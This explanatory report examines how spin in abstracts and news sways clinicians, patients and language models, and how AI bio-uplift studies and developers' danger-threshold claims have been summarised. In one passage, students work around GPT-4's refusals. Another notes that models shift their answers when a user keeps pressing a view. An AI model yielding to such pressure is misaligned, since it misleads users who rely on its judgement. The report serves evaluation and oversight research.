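*Are physiotherapists on guard to spot spin?* (Khanpara and Prakash, 2021) describes another experiment, in which the readers were physiotherapists. Their average rating of benefit was 6.1 with spin and 4.3 without, a difference of 1.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 2.8). This is more than twice the SPIIN estimate, although the two confidence intervals overlap.

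### Patients reading the news

Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, recruited 900 members of Inspire, an online community for patients and their carers. Each read one story about a drug, either with its original spin or in a rewritten version, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the drug was to benefit patients. The three trials, with 300 readers each, covered different kinds of research:

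| Research behind the story | With spin | Without spin | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or laboratory studies | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trials without random assignment | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Later randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

These differences are about 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations, roughly three times the effect in SPIIN. With spin, a drug tested only in animals or cells scored about as high as one tested in a randomised trial.

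Boutron and colleagues suggest that patients have less experience interpreting research, and that news stories contain more spin and fewer figures than abstracts. Their choice of stories probably contributed too. When several stories covered the same study, they picked the one with the most spin, and all 30 headlines were slanted. They also added cautions to the rewritten stories, such as a note that fewer than 1% of drugs tested in animals or cells are ever approved for patients. The experiment therefore compared spin with an explicit warning, so deleting the spin alone might have made less difference.

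Only about 1% of the people invited took part, and more than 80% of them were women. But more than half of the participants said they relied on health news when making decisions about their own health, so a slanted story could affect those decisions.

### Does spin change prescribing?

All of these experiments measured opinions about treatments the participants had no immediate reason to use. None tracked whether doctors went on to prescribe the treatments or patients went on to obtain them. A shift of 0.7 points might persuade a doctor who was already close to prescribing, or it might disappear once the doctor had read a guideline or talked to a colleague.

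In their 2017 review, Chiu and colleagues found only one study that looked at real decisions, and it is weak evidence about prescribing. Its researchers compared published articles on antidepressants for anxiety with the FDA's reviews of the same trials. Of 16 trials without a positive result, 3 had spin in the published article, and the FDA had judged those 3 questionable or negative. This suggests that the spin did not mislead the FDA, but it doesn't show whether doctors who had only the article were misled.

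Some evidence suggests that medical news can affect which drugs patients take. Boutron and colleagues cite an analysis of British medical records in which patients became more likely to stop taking statins after widespread coverage of a controversy about the drugs, though other researchers dispute that interpretation. Boutron and colleagues also describe patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, who began taking lithium after an early study suggested that it slowed the disease. Later research found that it did not work. In both cases, patients may have been reacting to the news itself, so a carefully worded story might have had the same effect.

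### Language models reading abstracts

Yun and colleagues gave 22 language models the SPIIN abstracts, 30 with spin and 30 without, and asked the models the same questions that the clinicians had answered. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, open models such as Llama 3, and seven models adapted for medicine. Spin raised the models' ratings of benefit by an average of 3.38 points, nearly five times the 0.71-point increase for clinicians. It raised every model's ratings more than the clinicians' ratings, including those of models that were good at detecting spin when asked to.

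Some of that shift may be reasonable. In one pair of abstracts, a trial added a second technique to a standard examination of the cervix. The spin version highlighted women with mildly abnormal test results, among whom the combination detected more disease (14.4% against 11.4%). The rewritten version gave the result for all the women (21.8% against 19.9%, p = 0.143). GPT-4o mini rated the benefit at 7 for the first version and 3 for the second. Since the two versions contain different evidence, even an ideal reader might rate them differently. But the clinicians read the same kinds of pairs and shifted far less.

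The models also carried spin into lay summaries. Yun and colleagues had all 22 models rewrite each abstract at about a ten-year-old's reading level, then had three of them rate the treatment's benefit from the summaries alone. Summaries of abstracts with spin scored 2.5 points higher when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the rater, 3.6 with GPT-4o mini and 4.3 with OpenBioLLM, a medical model. The gap depended more on which model rated the summary than on which model wrote it. No people rated the summaries, so these figures don't measure how much the spin would mislead a patient. It is also unclear whether the models made the spin worse.

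Asking the model to decide whether the abstract contained spin before rating the treatment reduced the average gap between the spun and fair versions the most, from 3.38 points to 1.14. Telling the model correctly whether spin was present cut the gap to 1.94, and giving the model its own earlier verdict cut it to 2.59. Some of the improvement may come from general caution. With the most effective prompt, GPT-4o mini's rating for the cervical trial fell from 7 to 4 for the spun version, but also from 3 to 2 for the fair one.

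Yun and colleagues repeated the tests on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using GPT-4o to write the versions without spin. The average gap was smaller, at 1.99 points, possibly because GPT-4o removed less of the spin than human experts had. Correct labels reduced the gap to 1.05, but the models' own verdicts left it almost unchanged at 2.00, and asking for a verdict first helped less than in the first tests. A prompt that works on one set of abstracts may have little effect on another.

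### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated this experiment with models released in 2026. Ajdovec and colleagues published work on outcome switching that year but did not measure how much spin affects a model's judgment.

In the closest follow-up, *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) varied the reader's question and kept the source the same. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, abstracts of clinical trials and asked about each treatment in a positive form ("Does X work?") and a negative one ("Does X not work?"). The two answers agreed on the direction of the evidence in 72.0% of pairs, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the positive question twice. Framing therefore lowered agreement by about four percentage points, a small effect next to the 23.8% of pairs that disagreed even when both questions were positive.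 The effect grew when a user kept pressing the same view over several turns.

*FramingQA* (2026) also reports that models can answer a question in law, medicine or finance correctly and then fail when the framing changes. The benchmark covers only open models, with up to 70 billion parameters.

Being swayed by a leading question is a different weakness from trusting a slanted source, so we can't tell from either result how much spin would affect a current model. The SPIIN abstracts are public, so the original experiment would be easy to repeat. A good score would need careful interpretation, though, because newer models may have been trained on both the abstracts and the papers that explain what is wrong with them.

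## How have null results on AI uplift been summarised?

Summaries have usually presented nonsignificant results from uplift studies as reassuring, although the studies were too small to rule out uplift that might matter. Some summaries have also described a "positive trend" toward uplift, which the data do not establish either.

### Who benefits when a study finds nothing

A drug company needs a trial to show a significant benefit on the primary endpoint, so it has good reason to recruit enough patients. An AI developer is better off if an uplift study finds no significant difference, which almost any weakness in the study makes more likely. The developer can recruit few participants, keep the sessions short, test a model that refuses some requests, or apply a strict correction for multiple tests. None of these choices is necessarily dishonest, and several also save money or expose fewer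 people to dangerous information.

The closest precedent in medicine is the reporting of harms, where "no significant difference" often means only that the trial was too small. But a drug trial that measures harms is usually at least large enough to detect the benefit the company hopes for. In an uplift study, the possible harm is the main result, so the developer has no commercial reason to make the study larger.

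Journalists, critics of AI companies, and researchers who raise money to study the risk may get more attention for an alarming result, so summaries of uplift studies can be slanted towards alarm as well as reassurance.

### GPT-4 and "at most a mild uplift"

An early example is OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which describes an experiment with GPT-4, then the company's most powerful model. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Each participant completed five written tasks about different stages of creating a biological threat. Experts who did not know which participants had used the model graded the answers.

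On a ten-point scale, the experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. The differences in completeness scores were 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 points for the students. OpenAI reported that none of these differences was statistically significant and summarised the study by writing that GPT-4 "provides at most a mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy".

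"At most" is a claim about the largest uplift consistent with the data, which is the top of the confidence interval. The text of OpenAI's article gives only the average gains, which can't support a claim about the maximum.

The claim that the gains were not significant depends on the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI tested five outcomes (accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and how difficult participants found the task) separately for each of five tasks in two cohorts, making 50 comparisons. It does not say how many it corrected for, but if it was all 50, each result would need a p-value of 0.001 or lower. With 25 people in each group, an effect with an 80% chance of passing a single test at 0.05 would have only about a 25% chance of passing at 0.001.

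In a footnote, OpenAI adds that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and so had not corrected for multiple comparisons. The footnote does not specify a cohort. If it refers to the experts, the confidence interval for their gain of 0.88 points could extend to about 1.9 points, and whether that is mild is a matter of judgment.

### Was the correction a mistake?

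Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, argued soon afterwards that the study should leave readers "more worried than comforted". The Bonferroni correction guards against p-hacking, the practice of running many tests and reporting whichever one happens to reach significance. Marcus thought that OpenAI's one obvious question, whether a model makes people more accurate, needed one test and no correction. He called the result the opposite of p-hacking, though he thought the error was probably inadvertent. He also pointed out that a nonsignificant result from groups of 25 cannot prove that there is no effect.

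Marcus is right that the correction was a poor fit for the study. It limits false alarms, but OpenAI had designed the study as a "tripwire" to give early warning of danger. A false alarm would lead to more testing, while a missed uplift could lead the company to release a dangerous model without enough safeguards. OpenAI also writes in its discussion that false negatives may be much more harmful than false positives.

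It is less clear that total accuracy was the right single test, because OpenAI does not report naming it in advance as the primary endpoint. If a drug company missed significance on its planned analysis and then pointed to a combined score that passed, we would suspect it of choosing the score after seeing the data. Marcus proposed a larger group of experts and a single test registered in advance, which would solve this problem.

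Some of his other arguments overstate the evidence for uplift. He wrote that experts were four times more likely to succeed at one task with GPT-4. That ratio is based on five people, since 4 of 25 reached the threshold with the model and 1 of 25 without it, counts he gives in a footnote. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favor about 17% of the time. He also compared the experts' gains on all five tasks to five coin tosses all landing heads, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so if chance had put slightly better researchers in the GPT-4 group, they would probably have scored higher on every task.

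### What OpenAI's headline left out

OpenAI provides much of the necessary context further down in its article. It acknowledges that the study could detect only very large effects, and that it limited the number of participants partly to avoid spreading dangerous information. It also writes in the discussion that access to GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". This wording fairly describes a positive but uncertain result, and is less reassuring than "at most a mild uplift".

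The small gain for students is also hard to interpret because OpenAI gave them the standard version of GPT-4, and they spent time trying to get around its refusals. The experts had a special version that answered dangerous questions directly. About 10% of the students' conversations with the model included a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts'. The students' 0.25-point gain therefore partly reflects how well the safeguards worked. Even so, OpenAI notes that on two of the five tasks, students with the model did about as well as experts without it.

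Other limits of the study could lead it to overstate the real-world risk. Participants only wrote answers, and OpenAI stresses that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat. A higher score may make little difference to someone who lacks the laboratory skills or materials.

The headline wording carried over into the news, much as spin in abstracts does. According to Marcus, Bloomberg reported that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk of helping people create biological threats. Anders (2024) called the result good news, "sort of", in the Semafor article *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*. Both reports went beyond the study, because OpenAI had measured neither the risk of an attack nor how easy it is to make a weapon. Semafor's headline attributed its claim to OpenAI, but it presented "at most a mild uplift" as a definite slight uplift,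 which the study had not established. Anders did quote other coverage suggesting that OpenAI wanted to ease policymakers' concerns.

### RAND's "capability frontier"

At about the same time, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported an experiment for RAND, an American research organisation. Fifteen small teams of researchers each had seven weeks to write a plan for a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and 11 also had one of two language models from summer 2023. Specialists in biology and security rated how feasible each plan was.

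Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between plans for a biological attack written with and without a model. They concluded that planning such an attack "currently lies beyond" the models' "capability frontier as assistive tools". In the report's abstract, RAND wrote more cautiously that the models "did not measurably change the risk".

A comparison of 4 teams with 11 can reliably detect only a very large effect. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the models would have had to raise scores by about 1.8 standard deviations, enough for the average team with a model to beat about 96% of the teams without one. Mouton and colleagues also acknowledge that differences between the researchers probably affected the plans much more than access to a model did.

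The claim about a capability frontier also needs evidence other than the absence of a significant difference, since plans written with and without a model can be equally good as well as equally bad. Low scores for the plans written with a model could support the claim, because they would show that people failed even with help. Mouton and colleagues do state that they didn't measure how far the models were from the frontier, and they recommend testing more models with more researchers.

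OpenAI made the claim stronger still when it cited the study in its own article, writing that Mouton and colleagues had concluded that language models "do not increase information access at this time".

### The largest laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help people do physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks and low-risk materials to teach themselves five tasks used in producing a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to have access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and 76 to have access to only the internet.

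The preregistered primary endpoint was completing a core sequence of three tasks. In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. Hong and colleagues counted everyone in the group they were assigned to, including 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions.

The difference is 1.4 percentage points in favor of the internet group. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one trial to the next, is:

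√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side:

−1.4 ± 1.96 × 3.8, or about −9 to +6

So the data are compatible with anything from the models lowering the success rate by about 9 percentage points to raising it by about 6. (This formula is rough for such small counts, and a more suitable method gives a range from about 10 points lower to 7 higher.) Hong and colleagues report that success was 0.79 times as common with a model, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

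The trial was less informative than its size suggests, because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without a model and 40.4% with one. They estimate that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. They would have needed about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with a one-sided test like theirs.

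### "No effect" and "a trend toward uplift"

An author could summarise this trial in two opposite ways and slant it both times. A developer might write:

> AI models had no effect on novices' ability to complete the core laboratory tasks.

The interval includes a success rate more than twice as high with a model, so the trial doesn't support that claim. To rule out meaningful uplift, the whole interval would have to lie below a margin fixed in advance, as in a non-inferiority test of harms. This trial would not meet that standard if the margin were 5 percentage points.

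Someone who wanted to raise the alarm might write:

> Novices with AI models showed a clear trend toward uplift, with success about 1.4 times as likely.

The 1.4 comes from an analysis that Hong and colleagues designed after seeing how few people had completed the tasks. It pools the results from all five tasks to estimate how much a model would help with a typical task of this kind. The estimate is 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (This interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the assumptions of the analysis are right.) The same analysis gives about a one in seven chance that models do not help at all with such a task. On the primary endpoint, the group with models did worse than the group without them, though two more successes in the group with models would have reversed the difference.

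In their abstract, Hong and colleagues avoid the worst of both versions. They give the primary result first, label the pooled analysis as post hoc and report its interval. Their concluding sentence is weaker. They write that models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures but "were associated with a modest performance benefit". The trial rules out an increase as large as the one they had planned for, but many people would also call a doubling substantial. The "modest performance benefit" refers to the pooled estimate of 1.4, which is uncertain.

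Hong and colleagues are more definite about growing cells, one of the core tasks, and write in the discussion that models "did improve" performance. Among all participants, 69% succeeded with a model and 55% without (p = 0.059). The difference was significant only among people who had attended nearly every session, although those with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several secondary endpoints. A drug company that claimed a benefit on this evidence would deserve criticism, but claiming an effect is the more cautious choice when the effect is a possible danger.

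The trial's organisers also published a public summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, which uses both kinds of language. Active Site writes that models gave no statistically significant advantage on the core tasks, and in the next sentence that the results "suggest a positive trend", because the group with models did better at 16 of 17 steps. That count is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a few persistent people can raise a group's results at every step. In the paper, Hong and colleagues estimate an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people progress further. Active Site does warn that its intervals are wide and that one or two lucky participants could change the main result.

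At least one news report led with a secondary endpoint. Quantum Zeitgeist's headline, *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices*, gives the success rate for growing cells but leaves out the 55% who succeeded without a model. The article later reports no significant improvement overall.

### "Less useful than expected"

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out. The forecasters were biosecurity experts, virologists and people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the core tasks without a model and 27% with one. Parry and colleagues concluded that models were "less useful than expected".

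This summary is fair in percentage points, because the trial's confidence interval excludes the 15-point gain that those forecasts imply. The case is weaker in relative terms, because the forecasters also overestimated how many people would succeed without a model. Their forecasts of 12% without a model and 27% with one give a ratio of 2.25, which is within the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that few novices could do the work, with or without models, than that models add little.

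The result had some influence on how dangerous forecasters thought AI was. Parry and colleagues surveyed 65 of them again about the chance of a large disease outbreak caused by humans in 2028. After learning the result, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

In a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, trial co-author Luca Righetti similarly wrote that the trial suggests the risk is lower than most experts had thought from benchmark results. He also warned that the trial may underestimate what models could do in practice, since people may need longer to learn to use them well. For example, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong.

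### Studies that found significant uplift

The same generation of models helped novices much more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little biology experience on difficult questions and programming tasks related to biosecurity. Participants worked either with the internet alone or with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The paper reports that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate", with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

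That interval is far from 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But 4.16 is an odds ratio, and "more accurate" wrongly suggests 4.16 times as many correct answers. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a large increase of 12 percentage points, which means about three and a half times as many correct answers.

The abstract also overstates a finding about safeguards. It says that 89.6% of participants with models "reported little difficulty" in getting sensitive information, but in the main text the same figure is the share who gave "no indication of difficulty". Participants who didn't mention difficulty did not necessarily report having little. The difference matters because Zhang and colleagues later argue that current safeguards hardly reduce misuse.

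Experts have also done better with a model on a written task. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), Anthropic describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. It reports that the 12 who used the model wrote "significantly better protocols" than the 6 who had only the internet, but the text doesn't give a p-value or the internet group's average. The protocols written with the model still averaged 4.3 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure.

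A significant result from so few people is better evidence that the model helped than of how much it helped. As with other small studies, a larger trial might well show a smaller gain.

Anthropic also ran what it calls an uplift trial on planning a biological catastrophe. All ten participants had Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic describes no comparison group without it, so the trial can't measure uplift in the sense used for the other trials. Graders judged that none of the participants had produced a plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, that result is compatible with a true success rate as high as about one in four.

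The word "significant" can mislead readers of these summaries. Anthropic seems to use "significantly" in its statistical sense when it compares the protocols. But in its June 2026 system card for a later model, it writes that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", where the word means "substantially". A reader who sees "no significant uplift" in a summary could therefore think the uplift is too small to matter, when the author means only that the study didn't detect any.

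### Which models and tasks the results cover

| Study | Models | People | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Two models from summer 2023 | 15 teams of researchers | Written attack plans | No significant difference |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 50 experts and 50 students | Written research tasks | Higher accuracy, not significant after correction |
| Hong and colleagues | Leading models from mid-2025 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | No significant difference on the primary endpoint |
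| Zhang and colleagues | Leading models from mid-2025 | 57 novices | Biology questions and programming | Significantly higher accuracy |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | 18 biologists with PhD-level training | Written laboratory protocol | Protocols reported as significantly better |

These results are compatible, because a model can improve someone's written answers without making them better at handling cells. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues' result is therefore poor evidence that models don't help people plan, and the gains on written tasks do little to show that novices could carry out the work.

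Null results also go out of date. Righetti, in a post for METR, reports that developers released four new frontier models during the laboratory trial, whose cost he puts at $1.9 million. He proposes repeating such trials about twice a year. A summary that reports "no significant uplift" without naming the models and the task can lead readers to apply the result to newer models. Of the five studies in the table, only Anthropic's used a model from 2026, and its participants did no laboratory work.

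## How do AI developers justify saying a model is below a danger threshold?

Developers mostly justify such statements with benchmark scores, the opinions of experts who have probed the model, comparisons with earlier models, and their own judgement. They rarely have an uplift study to cite. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, credits only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with such a trial by July 2025. Anthropic's trial had only 8 to 10 people per group. The indicator does not list OpenAI's GPT-4 experiment, presumably because that model was out of date.

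A developer can correctly conclude that a model is below a danger threshold without running an uplift study. But outside readers have often been unable to work out how the published scores led to that conclusion.

### From a test score to a public sentence

In October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. Its risk assessment shows how many choices a developer makes between running a test and making a public statement. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has two thresholds, High and the more serious Critical. For biology, High roughly means that a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. OpenAI can't watch novices try to create them, so it uses sets of questions instead and chooses a score on each that would suggest High capability.

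On one test of biological risk knowledge, the High threshold was 80%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI took the model's most frequent answer from 32 attempts at each question, and 78.3% of these answers were right. But the model had refused 9.4% of the questions. To estimate how much ability the model's safety training might be hiding, OpenAI also counted every refusal as correct, which raised the score to 85.0%. With this adjustment, the model passed the High threshold on three of four tests, and OpenAI classified it as High.

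GPT-Rosalind-6 is the same underlying model as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model at the time, but with different limits on what it will answer. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3% before any adjustment. A developer looking for reassurance could have published the 63.3% score and truthfully written that the model scored "well below" 80%.

OpenAI chose the less flattering calculation, but it also chose the tests, the threshold, the number of attempts and the wording of the conclusion. In a clinical trial, a reader can at least compare the paper with a protocol written before the results came in.

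### o1-preview and the three tests of 2024

A low score can rule out a danger only if the test is clearly easier than the harmful task and the model clearly fails it. Luca Righetti, who later co-wrote the laboratory trial of novices, applied this reasoning in 2024 to o1-preview, which OpenAI had released that September.

OpenAI had rated o1-preview "medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, meaning that it could help experts but would not give novices "meaningfully improved assistance". Under OpenAI's policy, a "high" rating would have blocked the release until the company had added enough safeguards to lower the risk. OpenAI argued that creating such a threat "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". It was preparing a laboratory study to test this with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but released the model before the study was finished.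 Its published evidence on laboratory skills came from three multiple-choice tests:

| Test | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (finding faults in laboratory protocols) | 74.5%, or 81% for the final version | About 79% |
| Gryphon (unwritten knowledge and troubleshooting) | 69.1% | Not reported |
| Cloning Scenarios (planning work with DNA) | 39.4% | 60% |

The model did about as well as experts on ProtocolQA, so it did not fail that test. OpenAI did not report the experts' score, which Righetti got from the researchers who made the test. The Gryphon test had no published expert score, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether 69.1% was good or bad.

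The model scored below experts on Cloning Scenarios. The test has only 41 questions, but even the 95% confidence interval for the model's score, about 26% to 55%, is below the experts' 60%. However, the test was designed for professional research, and a single question could take an expert with specialised software up to an hour. Some biological and chemical threats also don't require cloning. The only test that o1-preview clearly failed was therefore arguably harder than helping a novice, so the failure is weak evidence that the model couldn't help one.

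The model also answered the questions alone, but a novice using it could break a problem into parts and ask follow-up questions. In an earlier OpenAI test with long written biology questions, novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4o scored about 0% by itself on a set that seems to have been similar.

Righetti did not claim that o1-preview was dangerous. He concluded that he couldn't tell whether it met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and doubted that OpenAI could either. He also praised the company for publishing enough detail for outsiders to check. (His employer at the time, Open Philanthropy, had funded two of the three tests.)

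The later laboratory trial gives OpenAI's conclusion some support that the three tests could not have provided in 2024. Novices with stronger models did not do significantly better on the core tasks, though some uplift remained possible.

### What three developers reported in 2025

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, reviewed the reports for OpenAI's o3, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. His main complaint was that the companies published strong results and concluded that their models were safe enough, but didn't explain how the results supported that conclusion.

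OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. On the first of its four biology tests, o3 did so well that OpenAI described the test as nearing saturation, the point at which strong models all score too high to be told apart. On the other three, o3 matched or beat the experts. OpenAI did not explain why these results put o3 just below the threshold, or what score would have put it above.

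Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro "does not yet consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". This is a weak assurance, because it would also be true of a model that got people through most of those stages most of the time. Stein-Perlman added that Google gave no comparison with human performance on its six multiple-choice tests. That may be too strong, because the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits Google with reporting some human baselines for these risks, though they may not have covered all six tests.

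In its *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would give the kind of help with weapons that calls for ASL-3, its name for a stricter set of safeguards, so it released Opus 4 with those safeguards. It judged Sonnet 4 to be below the threshold and repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. That comparison alone is weak evidence of safety, since a model can be less capable than a possibly dangerous one and still be dangerous.

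Stein-Perlman also noticed that Anthropic's Claude 4 report left out an earlier warning about LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions. For an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company had written that Anthropic's version of the test was saturated and no longer a valid way to rule out danger. In the Claude 4 report, it used the test again and stated that the models were below the threshold.

In cybersecurity, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 did "generally" better than Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, but gave no scores. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed two of the three, so Opus 4 could have come close to a perfect result. But Stein-Perlman thought Google's cybersecurity scores were low enough to suggest safety, although Google had not published its thresholds.

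Critics can find faults only in results that a company publishes, so it would be unfair to conclude from these examples that Anthropic was the worst offender. The Future of Life Institute rated Anthropic's reporting on biological and chemical risks as highly detailed, with more than ten evaluations. Meta said it had tested Llama 4 for biological and cybersecurity risks but did not share the results.

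### One attempt or several

Elicitation can greatly change a score. Google at first gave Gemini 2.5 Pro one attempt at each task in its test of AI research skills and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

The model hadn't changed. A simple calculation shows how a few extra tries can make so much difference. If a model succeeds 15% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

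1 − (1 − 0.15)^*k*

With eight attempts, that is about 73%. (Google's score may not have been a simple success rate, and eight is only an illustration.)

Which figure is fairer depends on whether the user can recognise a good attempt. A programmer can often run eight versions of a program and keep the fastest, so for AI research the higher figure is closer to real use. A novice with eight laboratory protocols may not know which one works. The developer also has to set its threshold for the same number of attempts, because a threshold meant for single attempts would be too low for the best of eight.

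Different testers can also get very different results for the same model. On part of RE-Bench, another test of AI research skills, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.24 for its successor. METR had previously measured 0.51 for the older model. The gap between the two testers' scores for that model was therefore about ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic stated that its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's, which may well be true, but did not explain what the differences were.

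Poor elicitation makes models look safer than they are, but tests can also make them look more dangerous than they are. Most benchmark questions are short and contain all the information needed to answer them, while a real project takes weeks and runs into problems that the questions don't cover.

### From "cannot replace" to "cannot rule out"

In 2024, OpenAI claimed that models cannot replace laboratory skills. In 2025, Anthropic made a claim about its own evidence instead, saying it was not good enough to rule out the danger from Opus 4. Anthropic's approach resembles a non-inferiority test, because the developer has to show that the model is safe and adds safeguards if it can't do so.

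OpenAI used the same wording for cybersecurity in August 2026, announcing that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can meet that threshold by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". By the model's release on 3 September, OpenAI was definite, writing in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra "meets our Critical threshold".

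"Cannot rule out" is more honest than a confident denial based on weak tests, but readers can't tell from it how likely the danger is. A developer could use the phrase whether the chance is 2% or 60%. Anthropic did better with an earlier model, Claude 3, by estimating a 30% chance that the model would reach at least one of the company's warning levels within three months as people learned to use it more effectively.

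Developers have also begun to report more than one threshold for the same kind of risk. Anthropic now has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 if it could do the work of rare experts in developing new ones. On its Transparency Hub, a page of public summaries, Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. OpenAI similarly rated GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, as High in biology and chemistry and Critical in cybersecurity, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

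Two thresholds are more informative than one if the summary gives both results. Opus 5.5 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold", but someone who reads only that may not realize that Anthropic already assumes the model could help people make known weapons.

### Thresholds that move

A developer can also keep a model below a threshold by redefining the threshold. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, reports that Anthropic changed the definition of CB-2 in 2026. The definition had been about helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", but the new wording requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic called the change a clarification.

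If that account is accurate, the new wording makes the threshold harder to meet. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be below CB-2 despite its warning about help to well-resourced threat actors, though it said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. Under the older wording, the same evidence might have put the model over the threshold. The change may be justified, since a definition that any useful model meets can't guide decisions, but "below CB-2" would still mean different things in the two versions.

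*Section 2*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that Anthropic's new policy puts less emphasis on strict yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. The model had saturated many of the company's tests, so the conclusion that catastrophic risk remained low depended on judgement.

Developers have never attached numbers to some of the words that define their thresholds. In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind describes scenarios in which its models could "plausibly provide meaningful uplift". OpenAI's definition of high risk in 2024 also depended on "meaningfully", and Anthropic's CB-1 depends on "significantly". Without a number, readers could disagree about whether raising a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2% is meaningful.

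Developers can be more precise by giving numbers. To test for automated AI research, Anthropic checks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress, and whether the model could replace the company's research staff. Opus 5.5 scored 55.8% on a set of real engineering problems, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its staff would score 85%. Readers who disagree with the 85% figure can still see how far the model is from it.

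### Safe because the last model was safe

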